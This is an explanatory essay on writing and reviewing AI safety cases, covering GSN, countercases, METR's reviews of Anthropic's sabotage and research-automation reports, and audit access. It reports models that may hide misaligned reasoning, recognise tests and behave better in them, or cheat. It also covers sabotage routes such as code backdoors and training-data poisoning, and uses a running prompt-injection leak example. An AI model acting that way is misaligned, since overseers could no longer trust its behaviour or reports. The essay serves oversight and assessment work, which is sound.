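A writer could also draw the same branch as a diagram. The most widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a rectangle represents a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram represents the method of dividing a claim (a "strategy"), and a circle represents a piece of evidence (a "solution"). Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context. A hollow diamond under a goal means that its supporting argument is unfinished. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* (2005) gives a small example of each symbol, such as the goal "System can tolerate single component failures" and a solution that is a fault tree for one hazard.

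In GSN, C1 would be the top rectangle, with the version and dates as context. The strategy, "argue over every source of confidential text", would go below it, followed by C1.1, C1.2 and S1 as goals. Each piece of evidence would be a circle. S1 has to be a goal because it needs evidence. If the writer drew it as an assumption, a reviewer might take it for granted.

A diagram lets a reviewer see within seconds that a claim has no support. In prose, a reviewer can miss the same gap if the paragraphs around it sound confident. *LLMs as Judges* lists other problems with prose, including ambiguous English and cross-references that interrupt the argument. But a diagram's boxes have room for only a few words, and an arrow from E2 to C1.2 doesn't show why 500 test pages were enough.

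Hobbs adds that GSN cannot show which of several pieces of evidence matters most, and has only a limited way to show doubt. The second complaint is now partly out of date, because the current GSN standard has an extension that lets users draw a challenge to any part of an argument and mark that part as defeated.

Drawing a diagram may also affect how its author thinks. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of people's arguments. In his 2019 paper, Hobbs cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust information that supports what one already believes, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. Since that reason would apply equally to someone writing prose, the experiment is a weak reason to avoid GSN, but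 it is a good reason to record defeaters in any notation.

If the reviewer could choose, I expect most AI cases would work best with a one-page diagram of the top two or three levels, followed by text that uses the same labels and looks like the worked branch.

The diagram shows how the claims fit together, and the text explains each step. Every label should appear in both, and whoever changes the diagram or the text must update the other to match.

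### Why reviewers end up checking the presentation

A complete safety case is far larger than this branch. *LLMs as Judges* mentions one for an air traffic control system that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. If the writer has not laid out the argument, the reviewer has to reconstruct it from those pages. The safety researcher Tim Kelly called this work "industrial archaeology", and a reviewer who has to do it may end up assessing only the presentation.

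The order of review helps to explain this. The GSN standard, which builds on Kelly's work, sets out four stages. Reviewers first work out what the argument is. They then check its structure for faults such as circular reasoning and unsupported claims. Next, they check whether the wording is complete and unambiguous. They ask whether the premises are convincing and look for defeaters only in the last stage, which takes the most effort and the most knowledge of the system.

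A reviewer who has 20 hours and spends 18 of them finding the argument has two left to criticise it. But even someone who knows nothing about the system can spot inconsistent labels and missing dates on any page. The developer can also fix these easily, so both sides may think the review went well.

The writer can save the reviewer much of this work by giving the exact page or file for each piece of evidence and naming the two or three steps the writer is least sure of. A reviewer who finds a weak step that the writer didn't mention has reason to wonder what else is missing, so these steps are worth naming even if the writer worries that doing so invites rejection.

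### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

Even when the argument is clearly laid out, its writer is prone to confirmation bias, because the writer's task is to support the system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider outside review a good defence, but one that usually comes late and only occasionally. They therefore want the developer to search for defeaters systematically from the start and to keep the results as part of the case, much as engineers keep a hazard log.

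One way to organise the search is to write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite of the top claim. In the browsing example, the countercase's top claim would be that hidden instructions will cause a serious leak from at least one customer by 14 June. Its writer would have to find the most plausible route to a leak and support each step with evidence. This can reveal problems that a list of defeaters misses, because several faults that look minor on their own may together allow a leak.

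Hobbs's company, BlackBerry QNX, has tried something similar with an operating system certified for use in cars. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six safety cases for the product, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, it asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe and then tried to eliminate each argument. The engineers found more than twenty problems that earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and the company sent the certification body thirteen requests to continue while it fixed them.

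Before 2018, the company asked programmers whether they followed the rule to publish the results of an automated code check with every change. They said yes, and an audit of a random sample supported their answer. In 2018 it asked whether they could think of a time when someone had not followed the rule. Some said that colleagues did not always publish new results after revising a change. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

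This is a company's account of its own work, which had no comparison group. A fresh look by any method might have found some of the same problems, and Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found the ones he describes. Changing the question is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides more controlled evidence from two experiments on how well people judge a language model's answers to difficult questions. Neither experiment involved safety cases, but the participants were in a similar position to a reviewer because they had to evaluate claims from a source that knew more than they did and was usually right.

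In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model that, when asked directly, had answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both options. This group got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers.

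When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. Recchia and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. However, the stated confidence of those who read both arguments matched their results less well, probably because trusting the model was the right choice on most questions.

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list, written by the same model, of points to research to check the answer. The list did not help. Those who had it got 73% right, against 74% for those who did not, and in the first wave of 67 participants they did significantly worse. Outside experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely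 to lead to anything useful.

People in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. They seem to have treated confirmation of any part of the answer as support for the whole. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer in the second wave did not prevent this. A separate group of only ten people, who were not randomly assigned, did the research without AI and got 73% right.

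The two experiments give some support to countercases but none to a developer's own list of points to check. A countercase resembles the opposing arguments in the first experiment, which helped most when the source was wrong, and that is when a safety review matters most. A developer's list of defeaters for its own system is more like the research list in the second experiment. It is still useful as a record, but it should not determine where the reviewer looks. Somebody who did not write the safety case should write the countercase, and reviewers should ideally receive both before they read the developer's summary.

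Professional reviewers have more expertise and time than these participants, so they may be less easily led. But many of the participants who corrected the model did so after noticing that it had contradicted itself. Months of editing will remove most contradictions from a safety case but may not correct its errors.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers construct their arguments. One framework they cite puts evidence directly below the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to explain why that evidence rules out a new kind of attack.

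Every argument has to reach evidence eventually, but Bloomfield and Rushby require a written explanation between claim and evidence even in their simplest step, which has one of each. "No risk" of any novel attack is also far too broad a claim for a single step. A writer would first have to divide it into claims about particular attacks, attackers and the tests that represent them.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal that reviewers should read "risk cases" alongside safety cases. They point out that Haddon-Cave's risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This is a weak objection to countercases, because the Ministry rejected a different name and purpose for the main document, whereas a countercase is a second document that helps reviewers test the first.

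Their own alternative is a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The diagram places two hazardous events below that goal. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and the other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the diagram covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This improves on a case that relies only on tests before release, because it leads the writer to record decisions about training data and methods.

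By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, however, the diagram is also incomplete, because controlling two hazards does not rule out a catastrophe without evidence that no other hazard could cause one. Feakins and colleagues offer the two as examples, so they would presumably add more in a real case. They would start from a log of hazards that engineers keep throughout development, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

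Some AI researchers doubt that constructing safety cases better would be enough. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a case that engineers begin early and keep open to defeat. Greenblatt's worry applies more to a case that a team assembles in the last weeks before a launch it already expects to go ahead.

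### Language models as reviewers

Developers may also ask a language model to review a draft. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on existing safety and security cases for a lane management system, a self-driving car's prediction software, an infusion pump and a messaging server. The researchers asked for a separate review against each of the GSN standard's four stages, using three styles of instruction, and repeated every request five times, which produced 960 reviews.

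The models could find real gaps. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the infusion pump case had no evidence for its claim to have dealt with overdoses, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The models did much better with step-by-step instructions. On a scale from 1 (fully informative) to 5 (uninformative), their average scores ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 when they received only a description of the task, and improved to between 1.1 and 2.05 when they also received steps to follow. One of the researchers gave all these scores. There was also no agreed list of the faults in each case, so nobody can tell how many the models missed.

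All four models also referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, and failed to list every duplicate label when asked to. Their overall ratings of the cases were of little use. On average, all the models rated the cases as middling, but they agreed on individual cases about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should test that on cases with known faults before relying on them.

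Most of what helps an automated reader also helps a human one. Each claim, piece of evidence and defeater should have a unique label, and the text should state every link that the diagram shows as an arrow. The researchers converted the diagrams into labelled text before giving them to the models. It also helps to ask about one kind of fault at a time. Every complaint should cite a label so that someone can quickly check that the item exists.

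The writer should not keep polishing the case until a model's review lists no more problems. Adding a sentence that asserts the evidence is sufficient may be enough to clear the review, and it would make the document read better without improving the evidence. Human reviewers should also write down their own view before they see the automated review. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw a model's answer first became more confident in it as they checked it, whether or not it was right.

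## Giving outside assessors the evidence behind the claims

Clear labels help a reviewer find each piece of evidence, but an assessor from another organisation may not be able to see it. In the browsing example, E2 is the test in which a filter stopped every attempt to send out a pasted document. A colleague who doubted the result could open the logs and question the engineer who ran the test, but an outside assessor has only a sentence in the safety case unless the developer sends more.

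The developer therefore needs to prepare a file to go with the case. For E2, it would contain:

- the 500 web pages, the log for each one, the filter's settings and instructions for rerunning the test, along with any pages the testers discarded and any runs that crashed
- facts that everyone on the team knows and nobody has written down, such as whether the person who wrote the test pages had also built the filter
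- the name of someone who will answer questions, how quickly they will answer, and permission for the assessor to interview engineers without their managers
- a list of what the developer removed, with the reason for each removal and the label of any claim that depends on the missing material

The list of removals matters because an assessor can allow for a gap only if they know about it. The list should separate material the assessor isn't allowed to see from material they can see but not publish.

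A developer can't avoid this work by handing over everything it has. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In his experience, an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and auditors primarily need access to people.

### How METR assesses a claim

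The best public record of this kind of review comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses risks from frontier models. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it published reviews of three risk documents by Anthropic. It rated each major claim on three criteria:

- Adequacy of information: did the developer explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have resolved by sharing more?
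- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer's confidence in it justified?
- Agreement: does METR think that evidence, from the report or from elsewhere, strongly supports the claim?

The ratings can differ for the same claim, and each calls for a different response from the writer. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches most misuse but gives no figure. The claim lacks information, and adding one number may fix it. If the developer gives a figure from a test that used only crude attacks, the claim lacks rigour, and the developer needs a better test or a weaker claim. An assessor that has run its own tests might agree with the claim in both cases.

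METR also grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it.

### The pilot sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine routes to sabotage, such as leaving a backdoor in code for a future model to use. More generally, it claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

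METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the evidence Anthropic shared with METR for its assessment. Anthropic provided the report's complete text, a review by one of its internal teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a key capability threshold. The two organisations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel for about two months. There was also an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the assessment depended on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why.

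One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that training had never directly penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception there. A model penalised in this way might have learned to leave those thoughts out, which would make an innocent-looking chain of thought weak evidence. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure had been negligible. When the assessors asked for details, it investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report.

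Assessors can ask about a fact only if they suspect it matters, and staff may not mention it because they assume everybody knows it or somebody has already checked. A checklist makes someone at the company look for such facts. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and interviewed one employee who had not seen them. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview is only a small check. The assessors also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

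METR agreed that the risk was very low but raised three significant objections. It thought the model might pursue misaligned aims without ever putting them into words, and might recognise tests and behave better in them. METR considered these two problems less worrying in a model with such limited abilities. It also couldn't tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, which its own staff would know.

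A smaller objection was that METR could not tell which evidence mattered most. It asked Anthropic to identify the results that would change Anthropic's conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. Such a list is useful in any safety case because an assessor with limited time would check those results first.

### The Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic similarly claimed in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It again gave the assessors the unredacted text and an internal team's draft review. This assessment was much faster. The assessors received the report on 11 February, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and returned a draft review on 25 February.

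METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the overall conclusion but is more critical of the reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR rated its agreement with this claim "uncertain", on the grounds that the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial and that outside tests had found misbehaviour Anthropic's had missed. In METR's own tests, for instance, the model seemed to cheat more often than its predecessor, although the comparison was not rigorous.

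The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do. It relied mainly on a small staff survey and had made few testable predictions about long tasks. METR added that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Some of the missing information would have fit in one sentence. Anthropic had written that it didn't trust the results of one test because it hadn't obtained the model's best performance, but it didn't give the score. METR asked, learned that the score was low, and withdrew its objection. Anthropic had also used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded the pursuit of power. It told the assessors that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Together with other details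 about the scan, this was enough to reduce a significant issue to a minor one.

Admitting an error had a more mixed effect. Anthropic privately disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Hiding the flaws would have been far worse, but a writer who reports a mistake should also say which other results came from the same method and whether anyone has rechecked them.

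Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, removing two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

### The section on automated research

The third document was part of Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026. A model that could do the work of researchers might speed up dangerous science or the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

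It treated AI research as an early indicator for the other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had already scored near the top on most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

This time the assessors received a confidential supplement containing an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs that AI research was accelerating, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. They could also use what they had learned during the Opus 4.6 review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

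The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

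METR also thought the wording might have influenced staff's answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

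Five people gave higher answers anyway. Three thought that the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought that it was already possible. Anthropic sent direct messages only to these five and then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The assessors saw only summaries of those exchanges. They had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had counted that missing answer as a no.

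The assessors considered the small sample a minor issue and were more concerned about whether anyone can answer such a question well. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of their judgements about the best performance possible from a model they had hardly used.

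Two of the objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic gave no argument for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and it considered only full automation. METR described a company in which AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction. Research there could speed up enormously without the model fully replacing the researchers.

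Despite all this, the assessors rated none of the issues as critical. Their scale measures whether an issue would change the conclusion, and they accepted the conclusion because of their own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field after months of public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some issues as critical if it had not supplied enough. An executive who looked only for critical issues could therefore have missed the main finding. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would also have lacked the evidence from public use, which came later. Outside assessors who agree with a conclusion because of other evidence should say in the first paragraph whether the developer's evidence would have been enough on its own.

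### What Anthropic could have written

Anthropic could have described the same survey accurately in one paragraph:

> We asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven put the chance below 50%, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. When we messaged the other five to ask what they had meant, four put the chance below 50% and one never answered directly. Because "below 50%" was the lowest answer employees could choose, these answers cannot show that the chance is very low.

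After writing the last sentence, the writer would have looked for better evidence, which Anthropic had. It told the assessors in correspondence how staff used the model, how the model scored on a capability index, and what kinds of mistakes it made. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough without evidence of its own.

A better survey would also have taken little extra effort. METR recommended letting people answer with any percentage, or adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a record of how long each person had used the model and with what access. The follow-up question should have gone to all 16 people, because those who answered "unlikely" could have misread the original question too.

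The argument needed more work than the survey did. Laid out like the browsing example, it would have had three separate subclaims: AI research is an early indicator for other fields, the model cannot fully automate AI research, and the model cannot greatly accelerate AI research in some other way. The survey would have supported only the second, and anyone drawing the diagram would have seen that the other two had no supporting evidence.

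The missing claim about acceleration mattered more as models improved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the same section of Anthropic's August report. METR again finds that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How strong a conclusion the access allows

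Even a careful outside review can depend on what the developer chose to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits in which the auditor gets deep, secure access to non-public information. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The example conclusions in the table are invented and refer to the browsing feature.

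| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can speak about | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; matches the best current practice | Mainly the properties of a particular system | "In the logs we received, the filter stopped all 500 attempts." |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in the system | "We reran the test, interviewed staff and read the release records, and they support the company's claim." |
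| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Auditors take progressively less for granted; neither level is feasible yet | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | At AAL-4 only: "We have ruled out any deception by the company that would matter to our findings." |

Access at any level could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of the company's computing use, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues would match the access to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start with AAL-1 and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

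METR's three reviews seem closest to AAL-1, although the staff interview and internal documents bring them closer to AAL-2. If the two highest levels cannot yet be achieved, no auditor can currently rule out deception by a determined developer. An audit report should state this in its opening summary, because a board member is likely to assume that "independently audited" means someone checked for deception.

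The levels are a proposal, and no regulator has to recognise them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies and would benefit if more companies commissioned audits. Still, the scale gives writers a short way to state the level of assurance, which audit reports often leave vague. Brundage and colleagues would have every report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when a key one stops being true, so a finding about version 4.2 with memory off would lapse if an engineer turned memory on.

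### When the assessor becomes the writer

Assessors may hesitate to write things that the developer won't like. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information could be published. METR then wrote a single public report about all four.

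The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication and their comments led to minor edits. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies withdrew besides the four that finished. If companies with worse results were more likely to withdraw, the report would make the industry look better than it is.

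The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It admitted that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

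Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but an assessor who needs to be invited back may demand stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't check whether its standards were uneven because they can't see what it left out. An assessor could reduce the problem by setting a standard of proof before seeing any results and by asking a colleague who has no dealings with the company to review the omitted claims.

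Money is not the main source of dependence here. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Without that access it could not do much of this work. The terms on which it has worked have changed several times:

| Assessment | What the company could stop or remove | What readers could learn about this |
|---|---|---|
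| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication; METR understood this as a check for confidential material | Anthropic made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto the whole review | METR could say throughout that it was reviewing the report; it disclosed that it had reworded one minor point |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto the whole review | METR could again say that it was reviewing the report; Anthropic redacted nothing |
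| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could leave or redact their own information, but could not veto the report | METR would not name a company that left, and noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Assessors inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but has no veto | METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers |

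The companies in the Frontier Risk Report exercise gave up their veto, but any of them could have left without anyone outside finding out. In this respect, the report was less protected than the earlier Opus 4.6 review. If Anthropic had vetoed that review, people would have noticed that a review they knew about had never appeared. The simplest protection is for the assessor to announce on the first day who is taking part.

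### Six assessors inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access for other assessors. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Readers need to know a review's tier because two reviews of the same company can carry very different guarantees.

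The arrangement gives assessors much of what outsiders usually lack. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the assessors as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Assessors who can put questions to staff nearby don't have to guess what to include on a checklist.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argued that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up. They would find real problems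 in the areas they had time to reach but know nothing about the rest.

The review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, so six people working full time on a comparable review could finish it in roughly three weeks. They could examine a few important arguments thoroughly each year, but not a whole company that constantly changes its models and safeguards. Chiodo's standard is even stricter. He told Krywko that nobody can audit a development role that has no counterpart on the audit team.

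Krell would still rather have the access than not, but he calls it a pilot and says people should treat its findings as those of a pilot. His objection is decisive against a claim to have audited Anthropic, but much weaker against a report on three named safeguards. The assessors can reduce the risk he describes by deciding before they start what to examine, based on how much harm a failure would cause, and by publishing a list of what they did not examine.

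More assessors would not solve the problem of independence, and might make it worse. Chiodo worries that assessors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Frontier Risk Report suggests that their concern is justified, since working relationships affected METR's judgement even when its staff did not share an office with the companies.

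Rotating the assessors would help, as would having METR colleagues outside the building challenge their drafts, but confidentiality makes the second check difficult. Clubic reports that a barrier prevents even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it excludes some of the people best placed to notice if the team had become too sympathetic to Anthropic.

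Assessors also need to consider whether a model responds differently to them than to other users. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An assessor using a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. The assessor's report should state what information the model had about its user, and the team should repeat important tests as an ordinary customer.

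Anthropic's power to redact remains the hardest limit on what the assessors can tell others. In November 2026, Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that this project was separate from the work of the six.

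## Writing for one reviewer or for a panel

The six METR employees at Anthropic can divide a safety case among themselves and compare notes. Many other cases go to a single reviewer, who needs a different document. One person can follow the whole argument, question its author and notice when a term means one thing on page 10 and another on page 60. But a reviewer who knows networks and not contracts may miss a mistake about what customers may upload, and has no colleague to catch it. A panel covers more fields, but its members tend to read the parts they know, so nobody may check whether the parts fit together even if an expert reads each one.

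### What extra reviewers can catch

A calculation with invented numbers can help a developer choose between adding reviewers and improving the document. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw. In 25% of cases nobody could see the flaw in the document, because the developer left out the log or setting that would reveal it. In the other 75%, each reviewer misses it 20% of the time, independently of the others. With h for the share of flaws that the document hides, q for the chance that one reviewer misses a visible flaw, and n for the number of reviewers, the chance that they all miss it is:

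h + (1 − h) × qⁿ

One reviewer misses the flaw 40% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), and three reviewers all miss it 25.6% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.008). Adding more reviewers can't bring the rate below 25%, because they all read the same incomplete document. Someone who knew only the first figure might expect three reviewers to miss the flaw 6.4% of the time (0.4³), which would be correct if their errors were fully independent.

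| Flaws the document hides | One reviewer misses | Two miss | Three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.0% | 28.0% | 25.6% |
| 10% | 28.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 24.0% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

Reducing the hidden share from 25% to 10% helps a single reviewer as much as adding a second reviewer would. With 5% hidden, one reviewer does better than three did with the original document, so better disclosure can help more than adding reviewers.

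Adding reviewers can reduce missed flaws more than disclosing more information does. Suppose a document omits the information needed to spot 5% of flaws, and each reviewer independently misses half of the rest. One reviewer then misses 52.5% of all flaws, while three together miss 16.9%. Disclosing everything would only reduce the single reviewer's figure to 50%. A developer can find out whether missing information or missed flaws are the problem by checking whether earlier reviewers had the information they needed to spot flaws that were discovered later.

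These figures also overstate the advantage of a panel, because they assume that every member reads everything. If three reviewers each read a different third of the document, a flaw inside one part has only one reader, and the chance of missing it rises back to 40%. Suppose also that a fifth of all flaws are in the links between parts, which nobody reads. The panel then misses 52% of all flaws, more than one person who read the whole document would. Even specialists who caught every visible flaw in their own parts would still miss 40%.

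### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured how much a verdict depends on who the reviewers are. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that in a larger experiment in 2021, two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

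For 24 of the papers in 2021, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Members of a unanimous panel may therefore have less reason for confidence than they think.

The organisers later showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 papers. Reviewers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

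The 23% can't be used to estimate how often safety panels would disagree, because NeurIPS reviewers were choosing roughly the best quarter of the papers, partly for novelty. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from personal opinion, after allowing for how harshly each reviewer marked. Personal opinion matters less when judging whether a safety claim follows from its evidence. The missed proofs are closer to what happens in a safety review, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how many there were.

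The ethics figures are probably the most relevant. One committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees were responding to something real, but each did not flag most of the papers the other did. The organisers attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag. A safety panel can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious objection, as METR does with its severity ratings.

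Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove quality either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Three safety reviewers may likewise agree even though none of them received the crucial log.

### Facts that only one member knows

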